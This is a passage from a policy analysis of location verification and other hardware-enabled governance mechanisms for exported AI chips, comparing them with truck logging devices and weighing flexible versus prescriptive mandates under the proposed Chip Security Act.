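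European police can query a truck's tachograph by short-range radio as the truck passes an antenna beside or above the road. The reply indicates, for example, whether the power was interrupted, the sensor had a fault or someone drove without a card. Police can use this evidence to decide which trucks to stop, but may not issue an automatic fine based on it. Once a truck has stopped, an officer inserts a control card and either downloads the digitally signed records or prints them. As with Nvidia's signed inventory reports, the signature reveals whether the data was changed after signing, but not whether the source supplied false data.

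In both systems, an officer can read devices from different makers because the rules fix the format of the records. The EU's more detailed requirements for sensors and cryptography are meant to make the records harder to falsify, and were not necessary for officers to read them.

### Cheating in both systems

FMCSA revoked 38 ELDs in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown*. It revoked at least 35 more in the first five months of 2026. Overdrive's *FMCSA sidelines nine more ELDs in ongoing device registry cleanup* (2026) reported nine in February, CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks 14 ELDs off list off approved devices* reported another 14, and CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reported another 12 in May. A source quoted in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* said audits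 had found devices that didn't report basic data such as engine hours or odometer readings.

Others may have been deliberate. Two of the devices revoked in May shared an address and owners with a third, Phoenix ELD, which court documents link to alleged cheating at a fleet of 200 trucks. Drivers there stated under oath that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours, CCJ reports. If they are right, the device itself helped the fleet cheat, and a rule that let the maker certify its own device could hardly have caught this. The National Transportation Safety Board had urged FMCSA in 2024 to tighten its requirements because of fake logs, according to Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*.

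Revocation did not always keep a device off the market, because under the old system a maker could easily register a revoked device again, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. In December 2025 FMCSA announced stricter vetting. According to CDLLife, officials will first check the maker's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures, then compare the application with lists of active and revoked products. These checks should catch a banned product that returns under a new name. They seem less likely to catch a hidden editing function, which someone would have to find by testing the device.

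The truck owner bears much of the burden when FMCSA revokes a logging device. FMCSA's *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025) required owners to switch to paper logs or other logging software at once and buy a compliant device within 60 days. After that, officers would take drivers still using the revoked device off the road. If Commerce withdrew approval of a chip's location mechanism, inspections would have to replace it until the owner could install new software, as paper logs do for trucks.

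European drivers cheat too, usually by making the tachograph record false data. A magnet on the gearbox sensor can stop it from registering movement, so the tachograph records a rest while the truck is on the motorway. Some drivers use a colleague's card. Police have also found tachographs that had been opened and altered. The EU has responded by revising the prescribed design. Since 2012, new tachographs have had to compare the sensor's readings with a second source of motion data, and smart tachographs can use satellite positioning for this. Every manufacturer has to adopt such changes, but an older truck gets them only when its owner replaces the tachograph.

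There are no good figures for comparing how often drivers cheat in the two systems. The number of revoked ELDs depends partly on how hard FMCSA looks for bad ones, and a tachograph stays approved even if someone puts a magnet on its sensor. But the American problems are more troubling for a regulator, because some devices never met the specifications.

The comparison also mixes two choices, since the EU both prescribes the design and requires independent certification. Canada shows that a regulator can require independent certification without prescribing the design. Its rules for logging devices are similar to the American ones, but an accredited body has to certify each device. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* contains 106 certified devices, far fewer than the American registry, and Transport Canada lists another 55 as revoked. Independent certification doesn't prevent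 every problem, although Transport Canada gives no reasons for the revocations and some of the 55 devices may be obsolete.

### How far AI chips are comparable

The American registry was hard to police partly because so many makers could enter the market. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so Commerce could have every mechanism tested independently, as the EU does with tachographs. A banned chip vendor also couldn't come back under a new name with the same product. But with so few companies, one or two could dominate the committee that writes a standard.

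Each chip's high value also makes thorough testing easier to justify. A $1 million security examination adds only $10 to the price of each chip if a vendor sells 100,000 of them. But the high value also gives smugglers more money to spend on getting around the controls. A truck driver who cheats gains a few hours' work and will probably look for an inexpensive method, whereas someone smuggling a thousand chips could afford to hire engineers.

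For chips, the Greek wiretaps and Salt Typhoon are better guides than truck logs to what a capable attacker might do, because truck regulators seldom have to worry about foreign governments. A government that wanted the chips could help smugglers extract keys, and could also break into the verifier's records to learn where every chip was. Those records would be at risk even if every chip's mechanism worked perfectly, so the security rules need to cover the verifier's own systems.

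The biggest difference between these cases and AI chips is how easily enforcers can reach what they regulate. A police officer can stop a suspicious truck within minutes, inspect the sensor and question the driver, and the FBI can take an American phone company to court. BIS officials can't enter a data centre in Malaysia without cooperation from the owner and usually the host government, and by the time they have it someone may have moved the chips. A remote check is therefore less useful for chips than the roadside antenna is for trucks, unless the export licence already gives inspectors the right to enter the site at short notice.

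## Does the choice change for features other than location?

In a timed location check, unlike most other governance features, part of the evidence comes from the verifier's own clock, and the chip's reply can't travel faster than light whatever happens inside the chip. This suggests an *observability principle* for choosing between the two kinds of mandate: a performance rule works only where an outsider can observe the result without trusting the mechanism that produces it. The Volkswagen case fits this principle because researchers could measure the exhaust without relying on the cars' software. If that software had been the only source of emissions figures, the legal limit would have been useless.

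Location only partly satisfies the principle, because a smuggler with a stolen key could fake the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a location check needs only reliable proof of identity from the chip. A rule can therefore leave the timing method open, provided someone examines how the chip protects its key.

With most other features, the outsider has to take much more on trust.

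| Feature | Outcome a rule could name | Can an outsider measure it? | What to prescribe or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip is not in a prohibited country | Largely, by timing replies | Protection of the key |
| Tamper evidence | Nobody can open the device without leaving a trace | Only for attacks the tester knows | The enclosure and its sensors, with regular visits |
| Software attestation | The chip ran only approved software | Not directly, but repeating some of the work helps | The root of trust and the list of approved software |
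| Metering | No training run exceeds a set number of operations | Only as an upper limit for a whole site | The counter, and how chips combine their counts |
| Renewable licences | A chip without a licence stops within a set time | On test samples, but not on a chip that a smuggler has altered | The circuit layout and a sample of finished chips |
| Connection limits | Only a set number of chips can exchange data quickly | Yes, if the limit is in the cables and switches | For a limit inside the chip, the circuit that enforces it |

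### Tamper evidence and software attestation

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows when someone has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls that contain a fine conducting mesh, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure wipes the chip's keys, or destroys the chip, when it detects an intrusion.

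A rule could require inspectors to be able to detect 95% of break-ins. But inspectors can't count break-ins that leave no trace, so regulators also need to examine how the chip's enclosure is built. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

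Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators should aim for tamper evidence rather than tamper-proof chips. The approach is modelled on nuclear inspection, where a country can break a seal but should not be able to hide that it did. Tamper evidence makes sense for data centres that inspectors visit, but it does little about smuggling, because no inspector will see the broken seal on a chip that has gone to China.

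Attestation of software relies entirely on evidence from the chip itself. Even a genuine signature covers only the work that the owner ran in the protected mode. As Petrie and Aarne note, this method does not stop the owner from running other software outside that mode.

An outside verifier can check some claims by repeating part of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a developer keeps a record of a training run, including the data and saved copies of the partly trained model. The verifier re-runs short segments to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. The verifier does not have to trust the original chip, but both sides have to trust the computers that do the re-running, since these handle the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting up a data centre both sides trust would take one to six years.

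### Metering computation

Metering counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs. The total used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, so some laws refer to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

An outsider can put an upper limit on the total without any meter. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, according to Petrie and Aarne. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the most that 1,000 H100s could do in that time is:

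1,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

This is half the EU threshold. Like the distance limit from a timed reply, it is only an upper bound, since the chips may have done far less. It also applies to a site, not a model, so a developer could train a model for a month at one site and continue at another. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

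To attribute operations to a model, chips have to pass their counts along with the data, but simply adding the counts can include the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds its own 2,000 again, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every contributing chip and update an entry only when it receives a higher figure. They estimate that the list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

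A rule would have to prescribe at least the counting method. If two vendors counted differently, nobody could combine their figures for a model trained on both vendors' chips. The counters also need protection from the chip's owner. The H100 already has counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence because people can access them through firmware and they were meant for debugging.

### Licences that expire

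A renewable licence keeps a chip working only while an authority continues to approve it. Approval has to be renewed because whoever holds a smuggled chip can block an order to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design based on small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance. Each operation uses part of the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops an essential function, such as addition.

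Petrie proposes spreading thousands of blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts the blocks could stay that small once they included defences against known attacks.

The Chip Security Act's June amendment leaves licences out of its mandate because they can stop a chip from working. A regulator could buy a few chips, withhold their licences and see whether the chips stop, but this would show only how unaltered chips behave. A smuggler who had bypassed the blocks would use the chip where no regulator could watch it, so licences do not fully satisfy the observability principle.

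Petrie therefore relies on inspecting how the chip is built. Experts would audit the chip's layout to check that every data path runs through several blocks. They would also take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for secret changes. However, a licence requires less trust than a location check in one respect, because the block stores only the authority's public key and so holds no secret for a smuggler to extract.

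### Limits on connecting chips

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, while running a finished one takes dozens or perhaps a few hundred. A rule could use this difference to prevent training but allow finished models to run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside that are just good enough for text.

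If the chip enforces the limit, an outsider has to trust the chip. But a data centre operator can impose the same limit with network equipment, and inspectors can then look at the wiring, measure the traffic and leave cameras behind. They don't need to see any code, and the same test works for every vendor's chips. After location, this limit is the best candidate among these features for a performance rule.

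A good performance rule needs an observable result, but even an observable result may be the wrong one to require. Developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but if the methods keep improving, every group of chips in a data centre could pass inspection while contributing to a prohibited training run.

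### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier can sometimes make a result observable by bringing its own instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features built into chips from devices attached to them. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so the verifier can compare it with the work the owner declared. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. The verifier can then add up the declared jobs, re-run a sample of them and see whether any computing remains unexplained. Some versions of both devices would work with existing chips, and neither depends on the chip's report about itself.

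With such instruments, a rule could require an operator to account for, say, 95% of its computing, but the accounting would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that an operator honestly declares as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work would then be missing from the declaration, and a dishonest operator could hide other computing in a gap that large. An operator could also disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% more slowly.

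These devices are also mechanisms that someone has to trust, and Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet the taps before anyone installs them. The observability principle as first stated is therefore a little too strict, because a performance rule can work with evidence from a device if neither the vendor nor the owner controls that evidence. But this helps only at known sites. A power meter might show that a thousand chips had left a data centre, but not how they were used afterwards.

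### How soon could each feature be ready?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four groups: deployable now, near-term (needing only engineering), requiring research and development, and speculative. Scher and Thiergart instead estimate how many years it would take to design and introduce each one.

| Feature | Ansari's rating | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Location from timed replies | Near-term | 2–4 years |
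| Tamper-evident chips | Not rated separately | 1–5 years |
| Software attestation | Near-term with commercial technology; needs research to resist governments | 1–4 years |
| Metering in the chip | Needs research | No separate estimate |
| Renewable licences | Needs research | 1–3 years, using firmware |
| Connection limits in the chip | Speculative | 3–5 years |
| Connection limits in network equipment | Near-term | 1–2 years |

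Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures, which assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The figures are two years old, but they are measured from the start of a serious effort, so waiting alone does not bring a feature closer. Ansari quotes an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

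Nvidia already offers a version of the location feature, but Scher and Thiergart put it at 2–4 years, mainly because they assume the adversary is a government that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough, and they think firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand a government, although cameras could help.

Connection limits would be available sooner in the form that an inspector can see, probably because a limit in the cables and switches requires neither a new chip nor proof that the chip can withstand tampering by its owner.

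### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another approach is to build one component that everyone has reason to trust and use it to check everything else. Petrie and colleagues call this *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the *guarantee processor*, through which all data would enter and leave. The guarantee processor could count operations, block connections to unapproved chips or require a licence. It could also sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the code.

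New rules would arrive as firmware updates, perhaps every three months. The guarantee processor could reject any update unless enough parties had signed it, for example five of seven governments.

FlexHEGs would combine the two kinds of mandate. The mandate for the platform would be design-prescriptive, since the law would have to require the enclosure and the guarantee processor. Legislators could state later rules as outcomes, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size without a safety test, and engineers would write the software to check compliance. Raising the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would take a software update but no new hardware.

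The observability problem would remain, but outsiders could focus on one component. They could read the guarantee processor's published design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen copies. That is more realistic than examining a whole AI chip, which is far more complex and full of trade secrets. The guarantee processor also wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could repeat a random portion of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 computing units, so double-checking one unit's work would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

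Some outcomes would still be impossible to achieve. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for weaknesses. No one can tell from the calculations whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Does this commit everyone to one demanding design?

Petrie and colleagues expect many readers to find flexHEGs overly ambitious, with good reason. The enclosure has to keep out a government's best engineers, let heat escape and preferably stay shut for years, even if a part inside fails. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Requiring flexHEGs would also bring back the risk of a shared flaw.

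It would also take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

In the original and most demanding version of the platform, each device would enforce the agreed rules by itself and never report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues abandoned that version because they concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in an untested device. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so even this platform would depend on knowing where the chips are.

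But a flexHEG is a set of functions that engineers can provide in several ways, and Petrie and Aarne describe four. Vendors could build the functions into new chips or reprogram processors that existing chips already contain. Someone could add hardware to existing servers, for instance by replacing the network card, as Amazon already does in some Nvidia systems. Or software on the server's ordinary processor could provide a simpler version. Early enclosures might consist of locks, seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that flexHEGs in general would take two to five years, but think a version installed beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

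This answers the objection about a single design better than the objection about difficulty, because the quicker routes give up much of the protection. Software can provide evidence of what a chip did, but it can't prevent the owner from breaking a rule, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that it would withstand sophisticated attackers with physical access to the hardware. If each vendor took a different route, auditors would again face several mechanisms of unequal strength. A law could reduce that problem by setting a format for the guarantee processor's statements and a minimum strength for the enclosure. But Petrie and colleagues point out that there is not yet a tamper-protection standard suited to AI chips.

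## Can a mandate start flexible and become specific later?

Nobody has yet measured how well timed location checks work across thousands of ordinary data centres. A regulator without such evidence can let companies choose their mechanisms for a few years and prescribe one later. CSET recommended this approach to location verification in September 2026, and the Chip Security Act allows it. The approach can work if the flexible years produce evidence that BIS can use to compare mechanisms.

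### Four ways to mix the two mandates

| Form | Who has to prove what | How a new method gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rule with a safe harbour: the regulator names a method it will accept, but allows others | A vendor using the named method shows only that it followed it; any other vendor must prove that its method works | The vendor adopts it at once, at its own risk |
| List of approved mechanisms: nothing else counts | The applicant proves that a method works before anyone may rely on it | The regulator adds it to the list |
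| Fixed interface with free internals | The vendor passes a test of its messages; someone must separately show that the key is safe | Freely if it fits the message format, otherwise after a change to the standard |
| Trial period, then prescription | Each vendor proves its own method during the trial; the regulator must then justify imposing one on everybody | Freely during the trial, afterwards only through a change to the rule |

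The forms differ in how they would treat Tee and Happel's proposal to identify chips by their physical quirks, or fingerprints, instead of stored keys. If signed pings were the safe harbour, a vendor could start using fingerprints immediately but would risk BIS later finding them unreliable. Under a list of approved methods, the vendor would have to wait for approval, so BIS could block fingerprints by being slow. A fixed interface might exclude them by accident, because a format built around signatures may have no field for a fingerprint. A trial would let the vendor test them on real chips, but if it ended too early, fingerprints would have to displace a mechanism that everyone had already installed.

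The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, an amendment to the defence bill, comes closest to a list of accepted mechanisms. It names audits, operator certification and pings, but the Secretary of Commerce can accept others. CAIS Action Fund says companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. That is true of individual chips, but the Secretary would still decide whether a new method of proof counts.

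BIS has also tried something close to a safe harbour. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it required applicants for one type of foreign data centre authorisation to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country. It named delay-based verification as one possible method but did not promise that it would always be enough. The authorisation was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which was no longer in effect by the end of 2025, so there is little experience to learn from.

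A trial also needs a default rule that applies when it ends. If the flexible rule stays in force until BIS acts, an overworked agency will probably leave it in place. Congress could instead provide that a named mechanism becomes compulsory on a set date unless BIS decides otherwise. Vendors that disliked the mechanism would then have a reason to produce evidence against it.

### CSET's proposal

CSET proposes that regulators first let each responsible entity choose its form of location verification, so that industry can develop and test solutions. BIS would accept any method that met CSET's four criteria, which for now means physical inspections or pings. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the approach or approaches it considered most suitable, or keep the flexible rule.

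Two parts of the system would not be left to each company. A single entity would be responsible for reporting that a chip was outside its intended location, however often the chip changed hands. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results.

How much flexibility this gives vendors depends on the responsible entity. If that were BIS, it would choose the method from the start. A third party working for several designers would probably use one method for all of them to save money. The testing period would compare mechanisms that different vendors had chosen only if the designers were responsible.

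Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement can't prevent all smuggling and should try to disrupt the large rings. Location verification would help by generating leads and making smugglers spend money on evading it. A mechanism could therefore do well in the trial even if it missed some chips, provided it exposed the people moving thousands of them.

### Does the cost simulation already settle the choice?

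CSET has some evidence about which method BIS would choose. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of inspections and pings in each and how many diverted chips each method would probably detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET adds that pings scale better as the number of chips grows, so their advantage should increase.

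There may still be reason to wait before requiring pings, even if they come out best in every scenario. Each of the 10 million scenarios is a set of assumptions fed through a model, not an observation. Running many of them shows that the result holds under different guesses about the inputs, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the scenarios share. The most important input is how often smugglers would defeat each method, and nobody has yet seen how smugglers respond to a compulsory ping system.

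Chips per dollar is also an incomplete measure, because a method that scores lower on it can still be worth paying for if it finds chips that other methods miss. As an invented example, suppose pings cost $10 million a year and find 5,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $40 million and find 8,000. Pings find 500 chips per million dollars and inspections find only 200. But if 3,000 of the chips that inspectors find belong to smugglers who have fooled the pings, a rule requiring only pings would miss those 3,000 every year. Inspections would catch them for about $13,000 each, which is less than a top-end chip costs.

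CSET's researchers don't consider the simulation conclusive. They say location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations, and he considers the deterrent effect on smugglers unknowable. He would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

The simulation seems strong enough to justify some immediate steps. BIS could certify an operator for the landmark servers and make pings the safe harbour for sites with a network connection. Most vendors could probably use pings without waiting for a new chip, since the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. This would give pings most of the advantages of a mandate while still allowing other methods.

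It also changes the trial's purpose. With two eligible methods, one of them apparently cheaper, BIS mainly needs to find out how well pings work in practice. It would learn little if each vendor kept records in its own way, so the rule should set the reporting format from the start, including how to count false alarms and chips that don't respond.

Even good records won't show what share of diverted chips a method detects. If pings expose 40 smuggled chips, nobody knows whether 50 or 400 were smuggled. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. BIS could estimate the share detected by staging its own diversions. With the owners' agreement, inspectors could quietly move 200 chips from Malaysia to Thailand, treat Thailand as forbidden for the test, and count how many the system flagged. They could also try to fake some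 of the chips' replies. The result would still depend on the inspectors' skill, but BIS would know how many chips there were to find.

### The Act's timetable

The June amendment provides for a first requirement and a possible stricter one, though it doesn't describe a trial. If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the latest dates would be roughly as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress |
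| September 2027 | Commerce publishes proposed regulations |
| December 2027 | The final rule and first requirement are due |
| December 2028 | The first assessment of enhancements is due, followed by one a year until December 2031 |
| December 2030 | Last date for requiring enhancements identified in 2028 |
| December 2033 | Last date for requiring enhancements identified in 2031 |

The original bill was faster at both stages. Rehman notes that it set the assessment of enhancements for one year out instead of two, and that it said Commerce "shall" require suitable enhancements, where the bill now says "may". She puts the worst case at about four years after enactment. It could be seven if each yearly assessment starts a new two-year period, as the wording seems to allow. But the dates are only upper limits, and she urges Commerce to act well before them.

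The assessments could supply much of the evidence needed for a decision. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to examine how each possible enhancement would affect a chip's performance, whether it would create new vulnerabilities and how easily someone could tamper with it. Commerce must also estimate the cost of defeating the methods at scale. That estimate is much more useful than knowing whether an attack is possible, because a smuggler with thousands of chips can't use an attack that takes a specialist a week per chip.

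Commerce must also recommend whether to loosen export controls for chips with enhanced mechanisms. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that loosening controls in this way would make vendors compete to build better security. If so, some vendors would be testing an improved mechanism before Commerce had to decide whether to require it from the others.

The timetable suits software better than hardware. Nvidia has been aiming to release a new generation of AI chips every year, so about four could go on sale between December 2026 and December 2030. But engineers settle a chip's main features long before its release. If Commerce announced in December 2028 that chips would need a new circuit, it would almost certainly be too late to include it in the 2029 chips, and perhaps in the 2030 chips as well. So the two years allowed for requiring an enhancement are barely enough for a hardware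 change.

It is also unclear whether Commerce could demand one, because the amendment excludes location mechanisms that need new hardware. The exclusion limits only what Congress directs the Secretary to do, and at the enhancement stage the Secretary "may" act but isn't directed to, so Commerce could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. A vendor would reply that the exclusion still shows Congress didn't want mechanisms that need new hardware.

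### Chips already sold

The Act's requirements would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner for the same use would not need a mechanism. Commerce could still check where it is, because the amendment lets the Secretary verify the location of exported chips by any appropriate method.

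Growth makes this gap less important than it first appears. Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production* finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If exports kept growing at that rate, no chips retired and an enhanced rule began in December 2030, the computing capacity abroad would divide like this:

| Date | Exported before the first rule | Exported under the first rule | Exported under the enhanced rule |
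|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| December 2028 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| December 2030 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| December 2031 | 1% | 29% | 70% |

Growth may well slow. If capacity only doubled each year, chips exported before the first rule would still make up an eighth of total capacity in December 2030. The figures also measure shares of computing power, and older chips would make up a larger share by number because each is less powerful.

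On either assumption, most of the capacity abroad when an enhanced rule took effect would have been sold under the first rule. Vendors could update the software on those chips but couldn't add a new circuit. Commerce's most useful initial requirement may therefore be that every electronic mechanism accept secure updates and that vendors install later improvements on chips they have already sold. The amendment doesn't clearly provide for this, because it applies enhancements to new exports and transfers.

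### What smugglers do in the meantime

Smugglers could use the flexible years to move chips before a stronger rule arrives. The central estimate is that they moved 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 230,000 a year. Three years pass between the first requirement and the last date for acting on the 2028 assessment. If the first rule achieved nothing and smuggling continued at that pace, nearly 700,000 chips could be smuggled in that time.

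Smugglers would also look for the weakest mechanism. Kondi describes China's acquisition of restricted chips as sustained and adaptive, exploiting gaps in enforcement and in coordination between jurisdictions. The June amendment would let requirements vary by region and by company. That makes sense if the risk also varies, but smugglers could respond by buying through whichever country had the easiest checks.

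The main reply is that prescription also takes time. Before Commerce could order every vendor to use one mechanism, it would have to specify the messages, keys and servers, and vendors would then have to build the mechanism. A flexible rule can start with mechanisms that already exist. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, chose their methods partly because companies or officials could introduce them within about a year. A weak check in 2027, followed by a stronger one in 2029, would stop more chips than having no check until 2029.

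This reply holds only if the first rule is strict enough to be useful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls pings the toughest of the Act's options, but vendors could choose an easier one. Commerce could reduce this problem by accepting only unannounced audits and by requiring pings wherever the risk of diversion is high.

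### Early choices and large vendors

A temporary choice can easily become permanent. By the end of a trial, vendors would have written software, customers would have approved it and auditors would have learned to read its output. All of them would then have a reason to resist switching, even to something better. CALEA's standard stayed in use largely because following it guaranteed compliance.

BIS can't remove this problem, but it can make changes more predictable. Approvals for each mechanism could expire after, say, three years, and vendors would have to reapply under the standard in force at that time. When BIS replaces a mechanism, it could accept both the old and the new one for a year. Vendors would pay for some duplicated work, but customers' chips wouldn't suddenly stop meeting the standard.

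Large companies would also have more influence on the standard. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. Most of the trial's data would probably come from Nvidia, so BIS might conclude that Nvidia's method works best simply because it had much more data on that method. Companies that sell location services, such as GeoComply, also have an interest in which method becomes the standard.

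BIS needs the large vendors' knowledge. A trial with published results would give it measurements in place of those vendors' private assurances and their trade association's public doubts. The trial would also help smaller vendors if BIS recruited some of their customers' sites for the tests, instead of taking whatever sites the vendors offered.

### Can BIS judge many methods?

A flexible rule creates more work for the regulator than one that prescribes a mechanism. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained and says this has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

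If six vendors each submitted two methods for each of three chip models, that would require 36 evaluations. If each evaluation took one expert four months, the work would occupy 12 people for a year, more than the ten employees the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to fund. The evaluators would also need hardware security skills that export officials don't usually have.

Accredited auditors could do most of this work. BIS would write the tests, approve a few laboratories to run them and charge vendors for the cost. If an official took two weeks to review a laboratory's findings, the same 36 evaluations would need about one and a half people at BIS. Canada already uses accredited bodies to certify truck drivers' logging devices.

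The auditors would need supervision, as New Zealand's private building certifiers did. Besides assigning the laboratories, BIS could repeat a few evaluations itself. The third party that CSET wants to run the landmark servers shouldn't also decide whether pings passed the trial, because it would gain business if BIS made pings compulsory.

However, auditors would not solve the shortage of people to follow up leads. Kondi investigated the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. Officials evidently have suspects they haven't finished investigating, and a good location check would give them more suspects.

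### When to prescribe

Before the trial begins, BIS should publish which results would lead it to prescribe a mechanism, so that it can't change the criteria later to suit the method it prefers. The figures below are only examples.

The clearest reason to require pings would be a year of good results under difficult conditions. For example, a ping test might pass 99.9% of chips at their declared locations in every major export region, including at small sites with poor connections, and detect at least 190 of 200 chips that inspectors had secretly moved. A high pass rate alone shouldn't be enough, because a mechanism that passed every chip would also have one.

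A large gap in security between vendors would justify a more specific mandate. If testers could extract one vendor's keys for $50,000 but failed to extract another's with $10 million, BIS should set a minimum level of protection for keys. It would need to require a particular circuit only if vendors kept failing to reach that level with their own designs.

Confirmed smuggling cases could show that one of the permitted methods is too weak. Suppose chips checked by yearly audits made up 10% of exports but 40% of confirmed diversions. BIS would first have to check whether audits catch more of the smuggling than other methods do, or cover the customers most likely to smuggle. If neither explained the gap, BIS should stop accepting yearly audits for high-risk sites.

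Governments could require a common interface before they prescribe the rest of the design. Separate formats start to cost money once a second government wants to check the same chips, and a shared format still lets vendors improve what is inside the chip.

BIS should also watch whether vendors use the rule's flexibility to develop new methods. If none came close to qualifying in two yearly assessments, keeping the rule open would have little practical value. If fingerprinting or another alternative was close to passing the same tests as pings, BIS could reasonably wait for the next assessment before excluding it.
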